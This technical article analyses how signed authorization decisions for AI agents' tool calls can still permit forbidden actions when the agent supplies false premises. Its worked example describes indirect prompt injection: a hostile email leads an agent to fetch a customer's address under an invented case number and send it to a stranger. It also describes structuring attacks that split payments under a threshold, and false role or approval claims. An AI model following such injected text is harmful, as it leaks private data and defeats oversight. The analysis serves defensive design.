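# Signed authorization decisions based on facts supplied by the caller: the confused-deputy risk in AI agent tool calls

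## Background: who decides, who enforces and who supplies the facts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a customer, sending an email or moving a file, and ordinary software carries them out. An organisation that gives agents access to real data may want to check each action first. It can put that check in a separate service, which compares the request with a written policy and returns "allow" or "deny". The service can also digitally sign its decision so that other programs can confirm where it came from, as can auditors later.

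An authorization service's decision depends on facts, some of which may come from the agent whose request is under review. If one of those facts is false, the service can apply its policy correctly, sign the result, and still permit something that the policy's writers meant to forbid. This failure is closely related to the confused deputy problem, which was named in 1988. In that problem, a party that lacks some authority induces a program that has it, the deputy, to use it on the party's behalf. In the original example, the deputy was a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records.

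### One tool call, from agent to tool and back

A language model only produces text, so it cannot fetch a customer record by itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives definitions of the available tools and writes a structured call that names a function and gives a value for each of its arguments. The host program around the model executes the call and returns the result, which can influence what the model does next.

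The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for these tool calls. A server offers tools, and a client on the agent's side requests the list and calls tools from it. The specification's *Tools* section (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them on its own, based on the user's prompt and its understanding of the situation. The protocol is very widely used. When the project announced a new version in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

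MCP carries the call, and a different standard, *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), covers the permission check. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, finished it in January 2026. *Authorization API 1.0* separates two roles. The policy decision point (PDP) is the service that evaluates a request against policy and returns a decision. The policy enforcement point (PEP) is the component that sends the request to the PDP and then allows or blocks the action.

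*AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), a draft that joins the two standards, contains an example with all the parts. An agent acting for a user named Alice needs a customer's details, so it calls a tool named `get_customer` with `id` set to cust-12345 and `case` set to case-67890. The tool's definition describes `case` as the case the agent is working on. The call carries an access token, a small digital document that the organisation's login service issues and the receiver can check for forgery. The token names Alice as the user and identifies the agent's software.

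A gateway between the agent and the tool server holds the call and acts as the PEP. It builds a request from the call and the token and sends it to the PDP, which replies with a decision that can be as short as a single true or false. If the decision is true, the gateway forwards the call, the tool server fetches the record, and the result returns to the agent. Otherwise, the gateway blocks the call. Where there is no gateway, the tool server acts as the PEP. The agent may also ask the PDP itself before it calls the tool, but the server may not trust the agent, and Tulshibagwale and Olivier allow the server to run its own check.

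Each component has direct access to only part of what the decision needs. The agent has Alice's instructions, the documents and messages it has read, and the arguments it has written. The gateway has the exact call, the token, the time and the network address the call came from. The tool server has the customer's record. The PDP has the policy and any information it receives or fetches. The company's case database would show whether case-67890 exists, is still open and concerns this customer, but the example doesn't include that database. A PDP could consult one, but Gazitt and colleagues place a PDP's internal workings outside their standard, so whoever builds or configures the PDP decides whether it does.

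### Four parts and four origins

The request from PEP to PDP has four parts. The subject is the user or machine requesting access, the action is the operation requested, and the resource is the target of that operation. The context, which is optional in the general standard, describes circumstances such as the time of day or the location. The first three parts can also carry properties, such as a user's department or group memberships. All these facts together make up the evaluation context, which is broader than the part named "context". A premise is any single fact on which the verdict depends.

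In the customer example the gateway fills the four parts as follows.

| Part of the request | Value | Where the gateway gets it | Who chose the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | alice@example.com | Access token | The login service |
| Action | get_customer | Name of the tool in the call | The agent |
| Resource | Customer cust-12345 | Argument `id` | The agent |
| Context: agent | Address identifying the agent's software | Access token | The login service |
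| Context: case | case-67890 | Argument `case` | The agent |

Facts can come from a verified token, from the tool call's arguments, or from what the PEP observes directly, such as the time a call arrived or the name of the tool. Since July 2026, MCP has required clients to repeat the tool's name in a header of each web request, so a gateway can block a tool entirely without reading the message body. Applying a rule about which customers Alice may look up still requires the arguments.

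The remaining origin is the PDP's own lookup. NATO's published access-control architecture has a component for this, the policy information point, separate from the PDP and the PEP. The PDP can use it to get a fact from the authoritative source, meaning the system or person entitled to state that fact. For the status of a case, the authoritative source is the case database. Many PDPs do no lookups, however. Gazitt and colleagues observe that many authorization systems are stateless, meaning that they keep no facts and rely on the PEP to send every attribute the policy needs. In their model, the PDP trusts the PEP to send correct values.

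The agent chose three of the five values in the table, but the three carry different risks. Suppose the agent writes a different customer number. The PDP then evaluates access to that other customer, and the tool, if it receives the same arguments, fetches that other customer's record. The decision and the deed still match, because the argument determines what will happen. The same goes for the name of the tool. The case number works differently: it is a claim about the world outside the call, and writing it down does nothing to make it true. If nobody compares it with the case database, it is a caller-supplied premise, a fact whose value the caller chose and nobody else checked. (The caller is the party whose action needs permission, here the agent. The gateway calls the PDP, but it does so on the agent's account.)

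In the finished request, the agent's identity and the case number are both plain strings in the context. The identity came from a token that the gateway could verify and the case number from text that a model wrote, but nothing in the strings shows this. A record of each fact's provenance, meaning who asserted it and how it reached the PDP, would have to be sent separately.

The agent also knows which of its arguments go into the PDP request. In the draft, the tool's definition maps arguments to the parts of that request, and the agent receives this mapping when it lists the tools. Tulshibagwale and Olivier intend the mapping to help the model supply suitable values, but it gives a careless or manipulated agent the same help as an honest one.

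The newest version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) passes more information through tool-call arguments. It no longer has sessions, so a server can't rely on the connection to determine that two calls belong together. A shopping tool, for example, now returns an identifier for a new basket, and the model copies that identifier into later calls as an argument. Under MCP's guidance for servers that authenticate their users, such an identifier "is a name, not a capability". Knowing it should not give a caller any right to the basket, and the server should check the caller's permission on every call.

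The mapping between the two standards is still in draft. The OpenID Foundation (2026) reported in June that its working group had adopted the profile as an official working draft, and the group published two newer drafts at the end of July. *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) presents the newer drafts with the same customer example, in which the user and the agent's identity still come from the token and the case still comes from the arguments.

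### Why a verdict might carry a signature

A digital signature uses a matching pair of keys, one private and one public. The signer's software computes a short fingerprint of a message and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then verify the signature. Verification succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. Login services protect access tokens this way, and a PDP can sign its decisions the same way.

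Gazitt and colleagues' standard allows the PDP to sign its response but does not require it. One reason to sign is that messages often pass through other machines, such as proxies. An encrypted connection protects data only between two directly connected computers, so a proxy that sits between two encrypted connections could in principle change a deny into an allow. The PDP's signature protects the response over the whole route. It also provides non-repudiation, which is evidence that the response came from the PDP, and this makes a stored decision useful to an auditor.

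A signature is also useful where the tool has no connection to the PDP, because the tool needs only the PDP's public key to verify a signed verdict. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) discusses an earlier scheme based on the same principle, SPKI, in which the party seeking access carries a signed certificate that specifies a resource and a kind of access, and a valid signature is enough to convey the permission. The relying party is whoever verifies a signed verdict and acts on it or uses it in an audit. It may do so long after the facts were supplied, or from a distant part of the network.

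### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's October 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a story he called nearly true, with inessential details changed. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a system directory named SYSX. Customers could name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to.

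Tymshare's engineers had also set the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used. It wrote these to a file in SYSX, where ordinary customers weren't supposed to write. To allow this, the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own home directory. SYSX also held the company's billing information, in a file named BILL.

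A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had a home files license. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over the billing file, destroying the billing information.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but nobody had thought of that name when the code was written, and some people might have a right to write there. A special check for BILL would leave every other sensitive file in the directory exposed. According to Hardy, the code that wrote the output was correct at first and became wrong when the engineers gave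 the compiler its license. Finding the problem in advance would have meant examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the customer who had started it and its license. It was supposed to use the license to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to indicate this to the operating system. Tymshare added a system call that let a program specify which of its two authorities it was using. If the compiler had requested BILL under the customer's authority, the request would have failed. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy concluded that the name of a file and the permission to write to it should be passed together as one object, called a capability.

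Ambient authority made the accident possible. Miller and colleagues define it as authority that its user exercises but does not select, and compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone judged worthy. The compiler asked for a file by name without presenting a particular permission. The operating system checked all the compiler's privileges, found one that allowed the request, and applied it. Miller and colleagues point out that Unix file permissions work the same way, because a program opens a file without choosing which credentials to present.

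Tool calls by AI agents have a similar division of roles. Surapani and colleagues note that one party may ask for a task, another pick the action, a third keep the credentials and a fourth receive the resulting request. Tulshibagwale and Olivier cite the confused deputy as a reason to authorize individual MCP calls carefully. A PDP evaluates each request against a policy before anything happens, which seems to be the safeguard missing from Hardy's story. But its decision may depend on facts supplied by the party asking for permission. Hardy's user supplied only a file name, while the agent that calls `get_customer` supplies both a customer ID, `cust-12345`, and a ground for access, `case-67890`.

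## A worked example: how a false premise becomes a signed allow

The `get_customer` example needs a policy and a signed verdict to show the whole failure. Tulshibagwale and Olivier's draft has neither because it covers only how the gateway builds its request. This section therefore uses an invented policy: a support worker may read a customer's record while working on an open case for that customer. A company might want such a rule to stop its staff, and their agents, from browsing customer records.

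Someone has to turn that sentence into a rule the PDP can evaluate. Suppose the PDP is stateless. Its policy file includes a list of support workers, but it has no connection to the case database. The request contains a case number, so the closest rule the policy writer can manage is this:

```
allow get_customer if
    the subject is on the list of support workers, and
    the context has a case number in the right format
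```

The rule no longer includes the words "open" and "for that customer" because the PDP cannot test either. The policy writer could have the agent send the case's status as well, but that would only add a second claim from the same source. There isn't much else the PDP could test with these inputs, even though the rule looks careless when written out.

### With a real case

Customer cust-12345 has complained about a bill. The company has opened case-67890 for the complaint and given it to Alice, who asks her agent for the customer's address. The agent calls `get_customer` with both numbers. The gateway validates Alice's access token (its signature, issuer, intended recipient and expiry date, as the draft requires). It then builds the request by evaluating short expressions from the tool's definition, such as `params.arguments.case`, and the PDP receives this:

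```
subject     user      alice@example.com
action                get_customer
resource    customer  cust-12345
context     agent     http://agentprovider.com/agent-app-id
            case      case-67890
```

The PDP finds Alice on its list and a case number in the right format, so it returns "allow". Gazitt and colleagues prescribe no format for a signed verdict, so the example borrows the one that Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, proposes for AI agents' tool calls. It is one person's draft and no standards body has adopted it, but it is detailed enough to work with. For this call the main fields would be:

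```
tool_name        get_customer
decision         allow
policy_digest    hash of the policy
payload_digest   hash of id = cust-12345, case = case-67890
issued_at        time of the decision
issuer_id        the PDP's identifier
signature        covers every line above
```

Farley forbids raw tool arguments in a receipt to keep private information out, but allows a hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.

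The gateway sends the call and the receipt to the tool server, which is the relying party. The server already has the PDP's public key in its configuration. Farley insists that the key come from somewhere other than the receipt, since a forger could otherwise enclose a key of their own. The server then checks that:

1. the signature verifies under the PDP's public key;
2. the decision is "allow" and the tool's name matches the call;
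3. the hash of the arguments it has received equals `payload_digest`;
4. `policy_digest` matches the policy now in force;
5. the receipt is less than a minute old.

All five checks pass and the server returns the record. This is also what the company intended, because Alice really is working on an open case for this customer.

### With an invented case

A week later, Alice has settled the complaint and closed case-67890, leaving the company with no open case for cust-12345. Someone who wants that customer's home address emails the support inbox, apparently about a late parcel. Further down, they instruct any AI reading the email to look up cust-12345 under case-99999 and include the address in the reply. Alice asks her agent to draft replies to the morning's mail, and the agent follows the instruction as if it were part of the job. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which hostile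 text in a document or a tool's output redirects the model.

The gateway builds its request as before. Only one string is different:

```
            case      case-99999
```

Alice is still on the list and the case number still has the right format, so the PDP returns "allow" and signs a new receipt. The tool server repeats its five checks. The signature is genuine, the tool's name matches, the policy is current and the receipt is fresh. The hash matches too, because the server received exactly the arguments the PDP evaluated, including the invented case number. The server returns the home address of a customer whom nobody is helping, and the agent puts it in a reply to a stranger.

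The case number was false before it reached the gateway, and every later step kept it unchanged. Nobody stole a key or tampered with a message in transit. A better signature wouldn't have helped, because a signature covers the PDP's answer, not the truth of what the PDP was told. Apart from the time and the signature, the receipts for the two calls differ only in a hash, so an auditor who has only the receipts can't tell which call relied on a real case. The auditor would also need the stored arguments and the case database.

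Agents do follow such instructions, though how often depends on the model. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five open Qwen models on a benchmark of injected attacks. Without a guard, indirect injection succeeded 22.3% of the time on average. The rate was 3.1% for the smallest model and 37.0% for one with 9 billion parameters. The largest model had only 27 billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

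The false case number can also appear without an attacker. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes in its threat model a wrong value that comes from trusted material, with no injected text. Alice's agent might find case-67890 in her old notes and reuse it after she has closed the case. The PDP would allow that call for the same reason.

### Who asserted each field

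The table goes through the call with the invented case, starting with the request and ending with the signed verdict.

| Field | Who asserted it | Who could have checked it | Did anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject: Alice | Login service | Gateway, by validating the token | Yes |
| Agent's identity | Login service | Gateway, by validating the token | Yes |
| Action: `get_customer` | Agent | Gateway and tool server, from the call itself | Yes |
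| Resource: cust-12345 | Agent | Tool server, which fetches that record | Yes |
| Case: case-99999 | Agent, copying the email | PDP, by asking the case database | No |
| Decision: allow | PDP | Tool server, by verifying the signature | Yes, its origin |
| Hash of the policy | PDP | Tool server, from its copy of the policy | Yes |
| Hash of the arguments | PDP | Tool server, by hashing what it received | Yes |
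| Time of issue | PDP | Tool server, roughly, from its own clock | Yes |

Most of the checks cover who sent the messages, whether they arrived intact, and whether they match one another. Only the case number needs to be compared with something outside the system, and the only component placed to make that comparison has no connection to the database.

A record of where each argument came from would have shown the difference between the two calls. *ToolFence* (2026) has a component that can label each argument as coming from the user, a named tool's output, or the model itself. The real case number would be labeled "user" if Alice had mentioned it in her instruction, and the invented one would be labeled with the name of the tool that fetched the email. *ToolFence* passes these labels to another language model, which judges whether the call fits the user's request. An argument's origin is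 only a clue to whether it is correct, because Alice could mistype a case number and the company's own case-search tool could return the right one.

### Accepting the case or looking it up

Now suppose the company connects the PDP to the case database. The policy writer can restore the missing words:

```
allow get_customer if
    the subject is on the list of support workers, and
    the database lists the case as open, and
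    the case concerns the customer in the request, and
    the case is assigned to the subject
```

The second condition already catches the invented number. The last two matter because a case can be real and open but unrelated to the record the agent requests.

| Case the agent states when asking for cust-12345 | Accept any stated case | Check only that it is open | Also check customer and worker |
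|---|---|---|---|
| Open, for this customer, assigned to Alice | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Invented | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Closed, for this customer | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Open, for another customer | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Open, for this customer, assigned to a colleague | Allow | Allow | Deny |

An attacker can easily get a real open case by filing a complaint of their own. If the company assigns that complaint to Alice, only the test of the customer stops the call. Sankar and colleagues include a similar test in their rules for an online shop, where an order must belong to the customer who has logged in. Across the shop, airline and telecom tasks in one of their benchmarks, 268 of the 1,702 calls their system stopped had tried to act on something the customer didn't own. Those tasks weren't built around attacks, so agents evidently make this kind of mistake even when no attacker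 is involved.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) applies the same principle to whole conversations. It instructs the judging model to treat a policy condition as established only when a tool result confirms it. If only the user has said that the condition is met, the judge must have the claim verified with a read-only tool before relying on it. If the tool result contradicts the user, the result takes precedence.

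Once the PDP can query the database, it hardly needs the agent to supply a case number. It could search for any open case that links Alice to cust-12345, so the agent would have nothing to misstate. The number might still be useful in a log.

*AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance* (Gazitt, 2026) has a rule that would exclude the weak version of the policy. Every input the decision depends on must be in one of five fields: the subject's type and identifier, the action's name, and the resource's type and identifier. Anything in the context is advisory only, so a verdict that depended on the case number there would break the rule. But the draft governs how login services issue tokens, not tool calls, and the rule is meant to make different PDPs read a request the same way. An invented case number would still be false if it were moved into one of the five fields.

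Even the full lookup would not stop the attack if Alice did have an open case for cust-12345 and the hostile email cited it correctly. The PDP would allow the call, and it would be right to do so, since the policy lets Alice read the record. The harm would come afterwards, when the agent sent the address to a stranger. Preventing that takes a rule about sending email.

### Arguments that fix the effect and claims about the world

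To distinguish the customer number from the case number, we can change each one and check whether the tool does something different. The customer number determines the effect of the call, but the case number changes only the justification, so it is only a claim about the world.

Tulshibagwale and Olivier give a second example that tests this distinction further. A tool named `transfer_funds` takes a source account, a destination account, an amount and a currency. The gateway marks the request "high" sensitivity if the amount is above 10,000 and "standard" otherwise. It also reads the user's roles from the access token to check whether the user is in the treasury department. The draft again does not specify the policy, so suppose that only treasury users may make high-sensitivity transfers.

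An injected instruction tells an ordinary user's agent to send 29,700 dollars to an attacker. If the agent states that amount, the PDP denies the transfer. If it states 9,900 instead, the PDP allows the transfer and the tool pays 9,900. Misstating the amount gains the attacker nothing, because the tool pays the stated amount. This holds only if the tool uses the same arguments that the PDP evaluated. If the tool read the sum from an invoice and used the `amount` argument only for the permission check, the amount would become a claim, and the agent could state 1 to pass the check while the tool paid the full invoice.

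However, the agent can make three transfers of 9,900. Each request is accurate and below the threshold, but together they move the full 29,700. No single request contains the missing fact, which is how much the agent has already sent.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) calls this a structuring attack and lists it among the limitations of the Open Agent Passport, a system that checks agents' tool calls and signs a record of each decision. Uchibeke founded the company that runs the system. It evaluates each call separately. A draft of the next version adds a running total for each agent over a sliding time window, which would catch three transfers by one agent but presumably not one transfer each by three agents.

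The PDP, or something it trusts, has to keep the daily total. If the gateway copied it from an argument named `paid_today`, the total would be one more claim by the agent. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps its own counters for each tool and leaves denied calls out of them, so that an attacker can't use up the allowance with requests that were bound to fail. *Agenra* (2026) counts a permitted attempt against the quota even when nobody knows whether the tool succeeded. This is the cautious choice, since a transfer that timed out may still have gone through. The total should also track the amount of money, because a cap of ten transfers a day doesn't limit how much is transferred.

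An argument that determines what the tool does can still do great damage. If hostile text supplies the destination account, the agent states the attacker's account number accurately and the tool pays the attacker. The PDP needs a rule about who may receive money, and it can apply that rule to the stated account because the money will go there. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) makes a related distinction between arguments that "bind authority" and arguments that mainly carry content, and sets a minimum level of trust for each argument. Under that scheme, a destination account and a case number would probably both need a trusted origin, even though a false destination only sends the money somewhere else, while a false case number gets the agent a record it shouldn't have.

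A gateway can also turn an accurate argument into a doubtful claim. In the `transfer_funds` example, the gateway names the action "domestic_transfer" if the currency is US dollars and "international_transfer" if it isn't. A dollar payment to a bank abroad therefore counts as domestic, even though the agent stated everything correctly. The threshold ignores currency, so 10,001 yen is "high" and 9,900 euros is "standard". Tulshibagwale and Olivier offer the example only to illustrate the syntax, and a real deployment would presumably be more careful. But a reviewer of such a mapping has to check what each derived label depends on, as well as where the raw value came from.

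Many tools mix the two kinds of argument. Uchibeke's sample policy for refunds requires an amount, a currency and a reason code. It compares the amount with a limit and the other two with lists of permitted values. The tool pays the stated amount in the stated currency, so the agent gains nothing by misstating either. But the reason code is a claim about what happened to the order, and the policy doesn't check whether it is true, so an agent can pick any code on the list. A denial comes with an explanation, which helps honest users but also lets a manipulated agent see which value to change. The system would sign the eventual "allow" like any other.

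### Roles, labels, approvals and omissions

A case number is only one form that a caller-supplied premise can take. Four others are common enough to look for in any design.

If a tool had a `role` argument and the gateway copied it into the subject's properties, an agent could write "supervisor" and get a supervisor's permissions. The February draft requires at least one field of the subject to come from the access token, so a mapping that took Alice's name from the token and her role from the arguments would comply. The `transfer_funds` example avoids the problem by reading the roles from the token, and *aiAuthZ* ties each session to a user whose signed messages the gateway has verified.

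Labels on a resource or an action carry the same risk. According to the documentation of *runtime authorization api*, a small open-source project, the client states in its request whether a call changes anything and how far to trust the source behind it. The server uses the first answer to set the default risk level. If the client is the agent, or software that repeats what the agent wrote, the agent can lower the risk level assigned to its own call by saying that a deletion changes nothing.

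An asserted approval is more tempting for an attacker, because one word can replace a human decision. In an example by Sankar and colleagues, hostile text in a tool's output claims that the customer has already approved a purchase exchange. Their system ignores the claim and requires the customer to confirm on a trusted screen. The confirmation is valid once, for that exact proposal. In the same benchmark tasks, the system stopped 338 calls that would have changed something without the customer's confirmation. *Agenra* instead lets the agent request actions but gives it no means of issuing an approval.

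In the last form, the caller omits a fact instead of misstating it. In *runtime authorization api*, the field for whether a call contains sensitive data is optional and defaults to "false", so an agent that leaves it out gets the same treatment as one that falsely sets it to "false". Rules with a "not" in them are especially vulnerable. For example, if the rule is "allow unless the record is under legal hold" and the PDP treats a missing `legal_hold` field as false, it allows the call. Sankar and colleagues' system treats missing data as an error and denies the call. Uchibeke's does the same, and malformed or incomplete requests caused 173 of its 2,419 denials in a public hacking contest.

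Leaving out an argument wouldn't work against `get_customer` in the February draft, because the gateway can't build the request without it, so the tool doesn't run. Tulshibagwale and Olivier's July example marks the agent's identity as optional. If a company marked the case number optional in the same way, the PDP could receive a request without a case number, and its decision would depend on whether the policy writer had anticipated the omission.

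## What a valid signature proves and what it cannot

In the call with the invented case number, all five of the tool server's checks passed, and a stranger got the customer's address. Writing down exactly what a PDP signs is useful for finding out whether better checks could have helped.

Let x be the evaluation context, p the policy version and v the verdict. The PDP computes v by applying p to x, then signs a message m with its private key k:

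```
m = ( v, H(x), p, n, a, t )
s = Sign(k, m)
```

H(x) is a hash of the inputs. The nonce n is a number the PDP uses only once, which lets a relying party refuse a second copy of the verdict. The audience a is the server the verdict is for, and t is the verdict's expiry time. As before, the relying party verifies the signature and compares the hash with the inputs it holds. It also checks that it is the named audience, that t has not passed and that n is new.

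### What verification establishes

Suppose a relying party accepts a verdict for inputs x, and the PDP never issued that verdict for those inputs. If the PDP never signed m at all, someone forged the signature. If it did sign m, it did so for some other inputs with the same hash, which is called a collision. There is no third possibility, so:

```
Pr[accepting a verdict the PDP never issued]  ≤  Pr[forgery] + Pr[collision]
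```

If the algorithms are standard and the key is secret, both terms on the right are negligible. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove a bound of this form for a personal language model that reads an archive of diary entries, quotations and its own earlier summaries. Their bound has three terms because two parties sign, one for the records and one for the policy.

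The argument also holds only if every set of inputs has one unambiguous encoding. In *PCM*, a protocol for messages between AI agents, Ghosh (2026) gives the example of one parser reading the number `1e400` as infinity and another rejecting it. Two programs could then verify the same bytes and disagree about what the PDP evaluated.

Cryptographers let an attacker choose messages for the real signer to sign, and count only a valid signature on some other message as a forgery. An agent that sends a false case number and receives a signed "allow" has not forged a signature, because the real signer signed that decision. A proof that a signature scheme is unforgeable therefore has no bearing on this attack.

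Once forgery and collisions are ruled out, a valid signature proves to the relying party that this PDP issued this verdict for these inputs and named p as its policy, but not that the PDP applied p correctly or that events happened in the right order. *CATP* (2026), which describes a local authorization system that issues signed receipts to agents, states that a receipt cannot independently prove the host's execution order or honesty.

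A valid signature also can't prove that a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where an agent's log carries a valid signature and each entry includes a hash of the previous one. The log records three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Verification authenticates the entries the auditor received but can't show which of these happened.

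### What an auditor can recompute

How much an auditor can do later depends on what the PDP signed.

| What the PDP signs | What the auditor can confirm | Can the auditor rerun the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict alone | The PDP once issued an "allow" | No |
| The verdict, the policy version and a hash of the inputs | Certain stored inputs are the ones the PDP evaluated | Yes, if someone kept the inputs and the policy |
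| The verdict, the policy version and the inputs, each with its source | The inputs, and the source the PDP recorded for each | Yes, and also with the caller's claims taken out |

A signature on the verdict alone is close to useless, because anyone who holds it can attach the "allow" to a different call.

The hash fixes that, but the auditor has to get the inputs from somewhere else. A plain hash also doesn't hide short inputs very well. A five-digit customer number and a five-digit case number have ten billion possible combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all. Ghosh's design mixes a random 32-byte value into each hash and gives that value only to the agent that made the call. The agent can then reveal the arguments of one call and keep the rest hidden, but an auditor needs the random value as well as the inputs to check the hash.

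*A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) hashes the inputs and the result separately, then hashes the two together and signs the combined hash. An auditor comparing two decisions can therefore tell whether the inputs changed or only the result did. In *CATP*, the receipt copies its policy fingerprint from the record made when the decision was enforced, so later edits to the policy file don't change what the receipt attests.

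An auditor who reruns the policy will find out if the PDP misapplied its rules, but not if the inputs were false. A rerun with the same invented case number returns "allow" again, which is correct for those inputs.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) builds an approval process on records that an auditor can replay. Each record holds the proposed change, a snapshot of the relevant context, the policy versions and the limits on what the agent may do. Several evaluators must examine the record before the agent receives temporary authority, since "A proof alone is a claim." But all the evaluators receive the same record, and those that only read it will repeat any false premise in the snapshot. The paper recommends including some that check the state of the system, and those could detect the false premise.

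A second program that repeats the evaluation can also share the first one's mistakes. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two separately written checkers that agreed on an archive of 144 test records. In a later review, both approved an otherwise valid payment request from which a required field had been deleted, because both treated a missing field as if it were present and empty.

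If the PDP signs each input along with its source, an auditor can find the facts that only the caller vouched for, replace each with the value least favorable to the caller, and rerun the policy. If "allow" changes to "deny", the permission depended on the caller's word. The caller may still have been right, but the auditor now knows which facts to look up. The source labels must come from the PDP or the gateway, because a label written by the caller would be another unverified claim.

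### Two worlds with the same bytes

Could a cleverer check of the signed data show that a premise is true? A short proof shows that it could not.

Let c be the premise "this case is open for this customer". Suppose the PDP reads the case number from the request and consults nothing else. The agent could send exactly the same request whether c is true or false. When c is false, it might do so because it followed instructions in a hostile email. The PDP has the same key and policy in both cases, so if it also picks the same nonce and expiry time, it signs the same bytes.

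Any procedure a relying party might use to judge c from those bytes, even a randomized one, has the same input in both worlds, so it outputs "true" with the same probability q in both. It is right with probability q in the first world and 1 − q in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so the procedure can't be right more than half the time in both worlds.

Alpay and Alpay prove a version of this for signed statements in general. A verifier whose only evidence is the signed statement cannot decide in every possible world whether the statement is true. The proof doesn't assume that anyone lies, since the signer may be mistaken. In the archive they discuss, an assistant had confidently attributed a motive to someone the diarist knew. A signature could show that the assistant's text was in the archive, but not that the person had the motive.

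The proof depends on two conditions and no longer holds if either is broken. If the PDP queries the case database, it gets different answers in the two worlds and can sign different verdicts. If the tool server queries the database itself, it has evidence beyond the signed bytes. Using a longer key or adding a second signature from a service that read the same request leaves both conditions in place.

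The same argument applies to the policy, because the p in a signed verdict identifies a policy without showing that it is complete. Wang and colleagues consider an action that needs the consent of two rule-making bodies, where the first permits it and the second forbids it. If someone passes the PDP only the first body's policy, the PDP correctly answers "allow". They then imagine two worlds with the same official list of rule-making bodies. In one, a further body with a rightful say is missing from the list. Nobody can discover that body by examining the list, even if the list is validly signed.

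Compiler writers face a similar problem. A compiler can sometimes produce faster code if it knows that a library function leaves a certain pointer unchanged. *Build-Authorized Evidence for Opaque Calls* (Yi, 2026) describes a way to deliver such facts with an authentication code that ties each one to a particular build of the library. The authentication code prevents someone from substituting another library, but whoever issued the fact remains responsible for whether the function actually leaves the pointer unchanged.

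### The same point in odds

The two-worlds proof rules out certainty, but a signature might still count as some evidence. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

```
odds after = odds before × P(signed allow | c true) / P(signed allow | c false)
```

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. "Before" means after the relying party has read the request but before it has seen the signature. Suppose the odds that the case is genuine are 1 to 99 at that point. If the PDP signs an "allow" for any case the agent asserts, the probability that it signs is 1 whether or not the case is real. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 99.

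The request itself may be good evidence. If an agent has misstated a case only once in a thousand calls, the relying party can start from much better odds than 1 to 99. But that confidence comes from the agent's record, not from the signature.

The value of a weak check depends on where the errors come from. Suppose the PDP tests the format of the case number, and every real number passes but only one in ten careless errors does. The ratio is then 10, which raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. An attacker who knows the format will always write a number that passes, which brings the ratio back to 1.

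### Statements with speakers

Access-control theory had a notation for this distinction by the early 1990s. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) develops it to work out which requests a server should grant when they arrive through several machines. The basic formula is "A says s", where A is a principal (a person, machine, program or cryptographic key) and s is a statement. The logic has no general rule for deriving s from "A says s".

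Trust has to come in as a separate assumption. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, published the following year, define it like this:

```
A controls s    means    (A says s) → s
```

An access control list is a set of assumptions about who has the right to request what, each of the form "if A says s, then s is true."

We can now write the tool call as two statements:

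```
1.  PDP says (c → allow)
2.  caller says c
```

Suppose the tool server trusts the PDP about its rules, so line 1 gives it "c → allow". To reach "allow" it still needs c, and line 2 provides only "caller says c". The derivation is stuck unless the server adds a third line:

```
3.  caller controls c
```

This is the assumption that the caller is trustworthy about c. With it, c follows, and then "allow". A real PDP, however, usually signs a plain "allow" and leaves out the condition. Its reasoning, written in full, would be:

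```
PDP says (caller says c)         from the request
PDP says (caller controls c)     from how the PDP treats requests
PDP says c                       from the two lines above
PDP says (c → allow)             from the policy
PDP says allow                   from the two lines above
```

Each step is valid, since the logic attributes to a principal whatever follows from its other statements. The weak point is the second line, which assumes that agents can be trusted about cases. Probably nobody at the company decided this; the PDP has to rely on agents because it has no connection to the case database. A server that trusts the PDP on "allow" also relies on that assumption, which does not appear in the signed verdict.

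The logic also separates quoting from asserting. In "PDP says caller says c", the PDP quotes the caller, while in "PDP says c" it asserts c itself. Lampson and colleagues caution that a quotation doesn't show the quoted party said anything, because the one quoting "could be mistaken or lying". If a receipt stores the case number as an ordinary field, a reader can't tell whether the PDP was quoting the caller or asserting the number itself.

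"Controls" applies to one statement at a time, so a server can trust an agent's statement about which customer record it is requesting without trusting its statement about whether a case is open.

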